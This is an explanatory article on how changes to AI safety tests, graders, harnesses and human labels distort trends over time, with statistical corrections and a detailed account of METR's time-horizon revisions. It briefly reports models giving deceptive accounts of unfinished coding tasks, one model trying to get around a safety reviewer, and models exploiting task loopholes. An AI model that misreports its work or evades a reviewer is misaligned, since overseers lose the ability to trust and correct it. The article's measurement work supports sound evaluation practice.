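# Keeping AI safety trends comparable when the tests and graders change

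## How a change of instrument can produce a false trend

AI developers and outside researchers test the safety of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publish many of the results as rates. In one common test, the testers send a model several hundred requests it should refuse, such as one for help building a phishing website, and count the share it answers. In other tests, they put the model in a situation where a false report would be convenient. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with that model, describes one such test, which used coding tasks the model could not finish because network access was missing or the job was too large. The older model o3 replied deceptively in 47% of cases, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 in 17%.

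A safety metric tracked over time is a rate of this kind, measured for successive models. Readers take the series as evidence that models are becoming safer or more dangerous. That inference depends on the test staying the same, and often it has not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

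Government statisticians have long faced the same problem. The United States redesigned its National Health Interview Survey in 1997 without running the old and new versions side by side, and childhood asthma then appeared to become less common. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (van den Brakel and Roels, 2010) attributes this apparent decline to the redesign.

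### The parts of the instrument, and why testers replace them

The instrument is everything that turns a model's behaviour into a score. It has five parts. The tasks are the problems or situations the model faces, and the prompts are the exact words in which it receives them. The harness is the software that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools and records what it does. The grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model (also called a judge), scores each answer. The analysis combines the scores into one published figure.

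Any of these changes can move the score even if the model stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that a new grader can change the score even when the answers are identical. The score also depends on how the test harness reaches the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026), which sent harmful requests to 14 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores only because a filter in front of each model blocked every request. A tester with unfiltered access would instead be measuring how the model itself responds.

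A change in how answers are counted is easy to overlook, but it can greatly alter the failure rate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request on 1% of tries. Under a rule that counts one try per request, that request adds almost nothing to the failure rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that sampled 392 answers to each request and, in effect, counted the request as a failure if any of them was harmful. Under that rule, the same request would count as a failure 98% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

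Testers have good reasons to replace parts of the instrument. The most common is saturation, which happens when models score so close to perfect that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests was saturated by the time of GPT-5, and the company announced that it would stop publishing those results and switch to a harder set, on which it expected lower scores. Anyone who joined the two sets of results into one series would see an apparent drop in safety that came entirely from the change of questions. Attack prompts also become less useful over time, because developers train newer models to resist the tricks that worked on older ones.

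Some replacements correct mistakes. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after publishing them, because the first runs were misconfigured. The first version of *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), which tracks attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models, counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. Many of those answers were harmless, so the rule overstated harmful successes at least twofold.

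Test questions can also leak, so a later model may have been trained on problems or solutions that were posted online. OpenAI suspected this had happened with ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and added an internal version limited to recently disclosed flaws. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on the original version and at most 5.5% on the new one. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, since the problems differ in other ways, but plotting both scores on one trend line would be misleading.

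Finally, a tester who relies on a hosted grader can lose part of the instrument without choosing to. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI models grade student essays, first in Portuguese and then in English. Between the two rounds, the provider reclassified one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, as a legacy model, and the provider's service rejected all further requests to it.

### A worked example

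A developer tests model A with the old test, and it fails 12% of the tasks. A year later the developer tests its successor, model B, with a new test, and B fails 9%. The published series shows a fall of 3 percentage points. Then someone runs both models on both tests.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (older) | 12% | 7% |
| Model B (newer) | 13% | 9% |

Model A did not change between its two runs, so its drop from 12% to 7% is an instrument effect of 5 points. On the new test B fails 2 points more often than A. The apparent improvement of 3 points was a deterioration of 2 points, plus a test that was 5 points easier for A. With F(m, i) for the failure rate of model m on instrument i:

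F(B, new) − F(A, old) = [F(B, new) − F(A, new)] + [F(A, new) − F(A, old)]

−3 = (+2) + (−5)

The first bracket is the change between models and the second is the instrument effect. Van den Brakel and Roels apply the same idea to surveys, writing each measured value as a true value plus a bias from the survey method, *y = u + b*. The observed change is then the real change plus the difference between the two methods' biases, plus sampling error. A flat series therefore doesn't show that nothing changed, because a real change and an opposite instrument effect can cancel out.

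The change can also be calculated through B's result on the old test in the table. B fails 1 point more often than A on that test, and the instrument effect measured on B is −4 points, so −3 = (+1) + (−4). Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new test was 5 points easier for A but only 4 points easier for B, while the formula *y = u + b* assumes that each instrument has the same bias for all subjects. B is therefore worse than A by 1 point on the old test and by 2 points on the new one.

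A change of prompts can affect some models' scores much more than others'. Naphade and colleagues ran 14 models on the 2024 prompts and on the new ones, in English and with the same grader. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest, the average score was 0.06 lower on the new prompts. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.03 higher. Kimi K2 scored higher than Grok 4.3 on the old prompts (0.81 against 0.74) but lower on the new ones (0.62 against 0.72), so applying the same correction to every model can't restore their original order.

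Changing the grader can affect models just as unevenly. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one grader model score the same stored answers using twelve sets of instructions that were worded differently but defined harm the same way. The measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1.

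Sometimes the unevenness comes from how testers choose the tasks. OpenAI built several of its current tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This selection raises the older models' failure rates, so a newer model with different weaknesses would look better on these tests even if it were no safer overall. A model that never fails can also obscure a difference between two versions of a test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer in 5% of runs on one OpenAI test and in 7.3% on a "slightly updated" version of it, while GPT-6 Astra made no attempt on either. Some of Sol's increase may be chance, but testing only Astra on both versions would have given no hint that they might differ.

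### How uncertain a joined series is

Model A may no longer be available when the new test arrives. The developer can then make an overlap run, which means measuring some other models with both instruments, and take the average difference as an adjustment. Joining the old and new series with such an adjustment is a splice. The adjustment is itself an estimate, and the uncertainty that it brings into any comparison across the join is the link error. If the errors are independent, the variances add:

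Var(spliced change) = Var(A's old result) + Var(B's new result) + (link error)²

The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives the square root of this sum as the standard error of a change in scores on PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Between 2015 and 2018, the link error was 3.93 score points for reading and 1.51 for science. The link error does not apply when comparing two countries on the same year's test, or two AI models on the same version of a test.

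Suppose that each test in the example has 1,000 tasks, that the overlap run gives an adjustment of −4.5 points, and that the link error is 1.5 points. A's 12% becomes 7.5% on the new scale, so B's 9% is a rise of 1.5 points. The standard error of that rise would be 1.4 points from sampling error alone, but the link error increases it to 2.0. The 95% interval then runs from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 5.5. Using ten times as many tasks per test would reduce the standard error only to 1.6 points, because extra tasks for A and B don't reduce the link error.

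Adding models to the overlap run gives a better estimate of the average shift, but a single model's shift can still be far from that average. In the *AIR-BENCH Live* data, the standard deviation of the 14 shifts is about 0.07, which is larger than the average shift. Someone who spliced with the average would adjust Kimi K2's old score from 0.81 to 0.75, compare it with the new score of 0.62, and report a loss of 0.13 in a model that had not changed.

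### Four responses to a change, and what each costs

The simplest course is to keep the old instrument, which preserves every comparison. National statistical institutes do this for as long as they can, according to van den Brakel and Roels. But the old test continues to saturate and leak, and its known errors remain. With a hosted grader, keeping the old instrument may not even be possible.

A developer can instead declare a break, which means marking the point where the instrument changed and drawing no conclusions from comparisons across that point. Researchers studying obesity among workers did this with the American health survey, analysing the years before and after its 1997 redesign separately. Declaring a break is honest and takes almost no work. But it usually rules out the comparison people wanted, between the newest model and the one before it, and if the test changes with every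 release, the developer soon has no series left to analyse.

Splicing keeps the series going, but it requires an overlap run and adds link error. For surveys the overlap is expensive because both versions need large samples, and budgets often rule it out. Testers can sometimes use anchor items instead, which are questions they carry over unchanged from one version to the next. A splice works well when the shift is much the same for everyone. In Sunkavalli's study, a newer version of a grader scored the same essays 133 points lower on a 1,000-point scale. Calibration on a set of essays with human scores reduced that false decline to 0.1 points, although the graders still disagreed about particular essays. Long series need many splices, as in the chain-linking of price indexes, and the errors accumulate. Four independent links with errors of 1.5 points each have a combined error of 3 points.

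The most thorough response is back-revision, in which testers measure the old models again with the new instrument, or have the new grader score their stored answers. This removes the link. In the example, running A on the new test gives a difference of 2 points with a standard error of 1.2, compared with 2.0 for the splice. Back-revision is possible only if the old models still run or someone kept their answers in enough detail. Chouldechova and colleagues found that faulty comparisons often cannot be repaired afterwards without very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments for their own paper. Even when a model is available under the same name, it may not be the same version. OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions. Back-revision also changes numbers that people have already cited and acted on. When the OECD changed its PISA methods in 2015,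 it decided against re-estimating past results and included the added uncertainty in the error of the trend instead.

OpenAI currently re-measures a few recent models for each new card, which is back-revision over a short period. It also disclaims comparison with older cards, which amounts to declaring a break.

Upgrading a test or grader can make it more accurate but leave its new results no longer comparable with the old ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of the same AI model scored research proposals, some of which had known flaws. Qwen 3.6 separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly than Qwen 3.5, with the gap between the two groups growing from 1.9 to 3.2 standard deviations. It was also more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, and 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. A laboratory choosing a grader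 for new work would want Qwen 3.6, but for a chart that began with Qwen 3.5, the old version is safer until someone has run both on the same proposals. Even a crude grader that misses a fifth of the failures in every model will correctly show which way the failure rate is moving, although it will understate the rate for each model.

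## Replacing the grader model while the answers stay the same

Yang and colleagues tested two common ways of upgrading a grader by having different graders judge the same answers. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2, ending with M2.7.

The eight graders judged answers from four datasets that came with reference verdicts. In three of the datasets, the grader chose the better of two answers to a request. The graders judged 419 of these pairs from LLMBar, which was designed to mislead graders, 894 from PandaLM, and 1,997 from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots. In the fourth dataset, the grader rated 200 answers to technical questions on a three-level scale.

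Each of the two families has three upgrades from one model to the next, so the three datasets of pairs gave 18 comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested each one with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one grader was right and the other wrong to check whether chance could explain the split. If no upgrade made any difference, about one of the 18 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

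Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B was significant after the correction, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar it raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons was significant, even without the correction. Accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points between neighbouring MiniMax releases. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

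Swapping one MiniMax release for the next can still disturb a trend. The tests compared accuracy, and two equally accurate graders can report very different failure rates. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and that two graders each judge 95% of the answers correctly. One misses 50 harmful answers and makes no other mistakes, so it reports a failure rate of 5%. The other flags all 100 harmful answers but also 50 harmless ones, so it reports 15%.

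Better graders were still biased. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers in LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts and MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. Their study covers only two upgrade paths, and the MiniMax releases differ in many ways. It also used general comparisons between answers, while a safety grader usually has to decide whether a single answer is harmful.

Zhang and Yang measured the shift in the score itself, which is more relevant to a trend. In their study, Qwen became more lenient, but GPT-5.5 scored the same research proposals 0.73 standard deviations more strictly than GPT-5.4 did. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific assessment of each. So a tester can't assume that a newer grader will be stricter, or even that it will still tell good work from bad.

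Some researchers check a change of grader by measuring how often graders agree. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded sixteen models and Claude Opus 4.8 graded four others. Independent graders rescored 100 answers and agreed with the original verdicts on 89–94% of them. The study concluded that the change of grader did not explain its results. But even with 94% agreement, the failure rate could differ by 6 points if all the disagreements went the same way.

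### Verdicts that change between identical runs

The same grader may give different verdicts on the same answer. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined the open-source software that Japan's AI Safety Institute uses for safety tests. The software asks an AI grader for a pass or a fail but doesn't set the grader's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. The provider then silently applies its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some borderline answers disagreed up to about half the time.

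The usual remedy is to set the temperature to 0. Tamba tested this and other settings with 690 calls to graders from two providers. A temperature of 0 reduced the number of flips, but one or two of the seven borderline answers still flipped even when the grader had to choose the most probable next word every time. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting, so testers who use them as graders can't apply this remedy.

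Setting the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate only from 13.9% to 7.9% in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). The remaining flips probably come from the provider's computers. The paper points to small rounding differences and to the way servers process requests in batches. These differences matter only when the grader is almost undecided, as *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) explains, so the flips occur mostly on borderline answers and rarely on clear ones. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, only repeats one draw, which may be unrepresentative, as Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) point out in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*

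For a trend over many tasks, this noise is usually small. If the grader is equally likely to pass or fail 50 of 1,000 answers, and grades the rest consistently, the failure rate will vary between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.35 points. The noise matters more when a test has few tasks, or when one verdict can block a model's release. Changing the grader can shift results far more. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), AI graders decided whether to accept scientific papers. Repeating a run changed the verdict on at most five papers, but moving to a later version of the grader cut the share of accepted papers by 52 points for Claude Opus and 53 points for Gemini.

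A tester can ask the grader several times and take the majority verdict. This works well if the errors are independent. A grader that is right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time with five independent votes. But repeated votes from one model tend to be wrong about the same answers, and then the majority is wrong too. If the errors of any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then K votes carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

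K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on LLMBar. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04 independent votes. The correlation for the MiniMax models was about 0.7, which makes five votes worth 1.3 independent votes. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent voters would have, so their errors were still not independent.

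Repeated grading also can't make up for having only one answer per task. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the same stored models twice, with one new answer per prompt each time. A model with extra training gave unsafe answers 3 points more often than the original in one run and 5.5 points less often in the other. Grading the second run's answers five times gave consistent verdicts, but it could not have shown that new answers would reverse which model looked safer.

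The software around the grader can also bias the results. The script in that study counted an answer as safe whenever the call to the grader failed, and it did not record how often this happened. Under this rule, switching to a grader that more often refuses to read harmful text would make every model look safer.

### From the true failure rate to the reported one

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a grader that gives pass or fail verdicts. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If θ is the true failure rate, the flagged answers consist of real failures that the grader caught, θ × sensitivity, and acceptable answers that it flagged by mistake, (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). The reported rate r is their sum:

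r = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose an older model truly fails 10% of the time and its successor 6%. Between the two tests, the developer switches from a grader with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity to one with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

- Older model, old grader: 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 6.9%
- Newer model, new grader: 0.06 × 0.95 + 0.94 × 0.03 = 8.5%

The true failure rate fell by 4 points, but the published rate rose by 1.6. The new grader is better overall, and it produced a false deterioration mainly because it catches failures that the old one missed. Having both graders score both models gives the full picture:

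| | True rate | Old grader | New grader | Grader effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 6.9% | 12.2% | +5.3 points |
| Newer model | 6% | 4.5% | 8.5% | +4.0 points |

The measured fall would have been 2.4 points with the old grader throughout and 3.7 points with the new one. Both understate the true fall of 4 points because keeping the same grader multiplies any real change by that grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.59 for the old grader and 0.92 for the new one. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

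The grader effect differs between the models even though each grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both. Subtracting the two versions of the formula gives an effect of 2 + 0.33θ percentage points, with θ also in percentage points. The effect grows with the true failure rate because the new grader catches a larger share of real failures. A constant correction is therefore right for only one failure rate. Suppose the developer estimates the constant on weaker models that truly fail 30% of the time. The effect on them is 11.9 points, and subtracting it from the newer model's 8.5% would give a failure rate of −3.4%.

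The better method is to solve the formula for θ:

θ = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.069 − 0.01) / 0.59 = 10% for the older model and (0.0852 − 0.03) / 0.92 = 6% for the newer one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for AI graders.

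Testers can only estimate the sensitivity and specificity, by having people label a sample of answers and comparing the grader's verdicts with the labels. Suppose people label 50 failures and 200 acceptable answers for each grader, and each model's test has 1,000 tasks. The corrected fall of 4 points then has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.1 points to a rise of 1.1. The correction has removed the false deterioration, but testers can't yet conclude that the model improved. With ten times as many labels, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the interval would exclude zero.

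When failures are rare, most of the labelling effort should go into measuring specificity. If the new grader's specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the corrected rate for the newer model would be 5.0% instead of 6%. An error of the same size in its sensitivity would change the result by less than 0.1 points. The grader scores 94 acceptable answers for every 6 failures, so a small change in its false alarm rate changes the number of flagged answers much more than an equal change in its sensitivity.

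The correction also cannot work if the grader flags no answers. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the grader flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, relies less on the correction. A program first counts the violations it can verify mechanically, an AI grader then looks for others in the remaining runs, and the corrected rate is used only to check the main result.

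### When the grader makes different mistakes on different models

The formula can use the same sensitivity and specificity for every model only if the grader is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose the newer model writes longer, more cautious answers, and the new grader's specificity is 93% on those answers but an estimated 97% on the older model's. The newer model's measured failure rate would be 12.3%. A developer who corrected it using the 97% figure would get 10.1%, and the whole improvement would disappear from the results.

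*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. *Know Thy Judge* found that changes such as a different answer style can shift a safety grader's error rate by up to 0.24. So keeping the same grader for years does not guarantee a consistent measurement, because new models may write in ways that it grades less accurately.

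Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison less accurate. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, so he could check each estimate against the truth. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. After the shared correction, it appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the assumed rates.

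Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends that testers report J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a reason not to share the correction, but a small one does not prove that sharing is safe. On his mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 clearly behind, by 8.9 points.

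### Correcting with a sample of each model's own answers

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to assume that error rates are the same across models. Testers draw a random sample from the answers of the model they are testing, and people label it. The AI grader scores both the sample and all the other answers. The estimate starts from the human result and adjusts it for how the sample differs from the rest:

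estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (grader's rate elsewhere − grader's rate in sample)

Suppose people label 500 answers from the newer model and find failures in 6.4% of them. The grader flags 9.0% of the same 500 answers but 8.5% of 10,000 others, so the sample seems to have a slightly higher failure rate than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimated failure rate is 6.4 + (8.5 − 9.0) = 5.9%.

The weight λ determines how much the grader's verdicts affect the estimate. In PPI++, a refined version of the method, the analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here the best λ is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 6.1%. Its standard error is 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for the 500 human labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the grader would take about 700 more human labels. If the grader is poor, λ moves towards zero and the estimate relies more on the human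 labels.

The method therefore suits a series in which the grader changes. A new grader can make the estimate more or less precise, but it doesn't change the expected result, because the human labels set the scale. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Testers need a new set of human labels for every new model they test. When only the grader changes, they can reuse the old labels by running the new grader on the same answers, if someone stored those answers.

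In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only kind of correction that put Gemma 3 ahead, but it overstated the lead. Its estimate was 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true value of 4.8. Fiedler advises caution about every estimate made with a grader this weak.

### Regression models for grader effects

Testers who have verdicts from several graders on several models can analyse them all together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose regression models that estimate the effects of the grader and of the tested model at the same time. For a pass or fail verdict, such a model can take this form:

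log-odds of a flag = baseline + model effect + grader effect + (model × grader) effect

The regression uses the logarithm of the odds, which are the share of flagged answers divided by the share of unflagged ones. The last term is an interaction that captures any tendency of a grader to be harsher on one model than on another, beyond its general strictness.

The effect of changing graders can vary less between models when it is measured in odds rather than percentage points. In the example with two graders, the new grader raised the reported rate by 5.3 points for one model and 4.0 for the other, but it multiplied the odds by much closer amounts, 1.87 and 1.96. Dividing the newer model's odds under the new grader by 1.87 gives an estimate of 4.7% for the old grader, compared with its actual figure of 4.5%. This method becomes unreliable when failures are very rare, because false alarms then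 dominate both graders' results. At a true failure rate of 1%, the multiplier would be 2.5.

Testers can also use the interaction to check for favouritism. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* notes that AI graders tend to give higher scores to models from their own family. Replacing one company's grader with another's might therefore make the first company's models look worse and the second company's look better, and a single grader effect would miss this. To estimate the interaction, testers need both graders to score answers from both companies' models.

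Dubois and colleagues demonstrate their method on simulated data, where the true effects are known, but real graders may differ in less regular ways. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. A regression can describe this pattern only if it includes a term for answer quality. If all the graders are AI models, the regression shows only how they differ, and finding out which one is right requires at least one human grader.

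### When the human labels drift too

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) collects those labels only once, so they can't drift. The current grader repeatedly rescores a fixed set of labelled answers. Since neither the answers nor the labels change, any lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the labels must come from the grader. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, this check detected the change in all 60 runs. The check uses a statistical test designed for continuous monitoring. An ordinary 5% significance test, repeated after every new answer, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

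A fixed set of labelled answers can reveal that a hosted grader has changed without notice, but it contains only the kinds of answers that older models wrote. To find out how well the grader judges a new model, testers need labels for that model's answers. The people who provide them may apply a different standard from the earlier labellers, for example because the guidelines or the labelling company changed. Even the same people can shift their standard when what they are looking for becomes rarer, as unsafe answers do when models become safer.

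Psychologists have found such shifts in both directions. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted dots into blue and purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. In other studies, people became less likely to report a target when it was rare. The direction seems to depend partly on whether people learn after each decision if they were right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesion images, people who got this feedback became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, that effect disappeared, and a slight shift in the opposite direction was not statistically significant.

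People who label AI answers usually get no such feedback, because nobody has a more reliable verdict to give them. If they respond as the people sorting dots did, they will widen their idea of a harmful answer as models improve, and real progress will look smaller than it is. These experiments used dots and medical images, so the size of the effect for AI answers is unknown. But even a small shift matters when failures are rare. If the people labelling the newer model's answers wrongly count 2% of the acceptable ones as failures, a true failure rate of 6% will be measured as 7.9%, and an improvement of 4 points will appear to be only 2.1. Prediction-powered inference would reproduce this error.

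Testers can reduce the problem by mixing stored answers from the older model into the new batch, in random order and without saying which model wrote them. The same people then label both models' answers by the same standard. In the example, they would find failures in 11.8% of the older model's answers, where earlier labellers found 10%. The 1.8-point difference shows the drift, and comparing 11.8% with the newer model's 7.9% shows an improvement of 3.9 points.

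## Revisions of METR's time horizon series

METR, a research non-profit, measures what AI models can do on their own. Its best-known test produces a result called the time horizon, which measures capability rather than safety, but assessments of whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own rely on it. Programs score the test's tasks, so drift in AI graders and human labellers matters less here. But since 2025 METR has changed the tasks, the harness and the analysis, and it has documented these revisions unusually well.

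### The 50% time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

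The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current estimates, describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed to check the task. METR chooses a suitable harness setup for each AI model, runs the model about six to eight times on each task, and has human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

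METR then fits a curve to each model's passes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. At t = h the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours.

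A 50% success rate is an average over different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. In the first version of the series, published in March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

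### Version 1.1: new tasks and a new harness

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and the best models were approaching that limit. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. The altered and removed tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute.

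The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty at the top of the range. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

METR remeasured 14 of the 33 earlier models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the oldest models, would have needed major changes to the harness. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks with the old harness, Vivaria, shortly before OpenAI withdrew them, so their results in the new series combine the new tasks with that harness.

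Some horizons changed considerably (in minutes):

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Comparisons between neighbouring models changed too. In version 1.0, the November release of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March release. In version 1.1, the difference is 3%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's in version 1.0 and is 1.5 times as long in version 1.1.

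METR changed the tasks and the harness together, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses to separate the two effects. GPT-4o's horizon was 35% shorter under Inspect than under Vivaria, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% longer, while the average change across the five models was about −6%. Much of this variation may be chance, since a second run with the same harness would also give somewhat different results. But GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria, and METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the software and prompts around them.

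Three of the models also ran on the new tasks with both harnesses, which gives all four combinations (horizons in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, moving from Vivaria to Inspect shortened the horizon by 17% on the old tasks and lengthened it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks raised its horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. METR therefore has no single harness effect that it could subtract from every model's horizon. However, the differences between harnesses are small on the new tasks, which supports METR's view that most of the revision came from the tasks and from chance.

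### Why one doubling time stayed the same and another fell

The revision affected the trend differently depending on where the line starts:

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (joined series) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under version 1.1. The doubling time fell by 21%, from 165.3 to 130.8 days, but the growth rate is the inverse of the doubling time, so it rose by 26%. The estimated yearly growth in the horizon rose from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9.

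The trend since 2019 stayed the same because METR had no new measurements for its earliest part. It used the version 1.0 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the version 1.1 values for everything later, and spliced them together without adjustment. The three old points lie far from the rest, so they largely determine the slope of the line. The GPT-4 models, whose estimates fell most, are near the middle of the series, so lowering them bends the trend but hardly changes its slope. METR did find that the joined series fits a straight line slightly less well. In the series that begins in 2023, the same GPT-4 models come first, so lowering them makes the line steeper.

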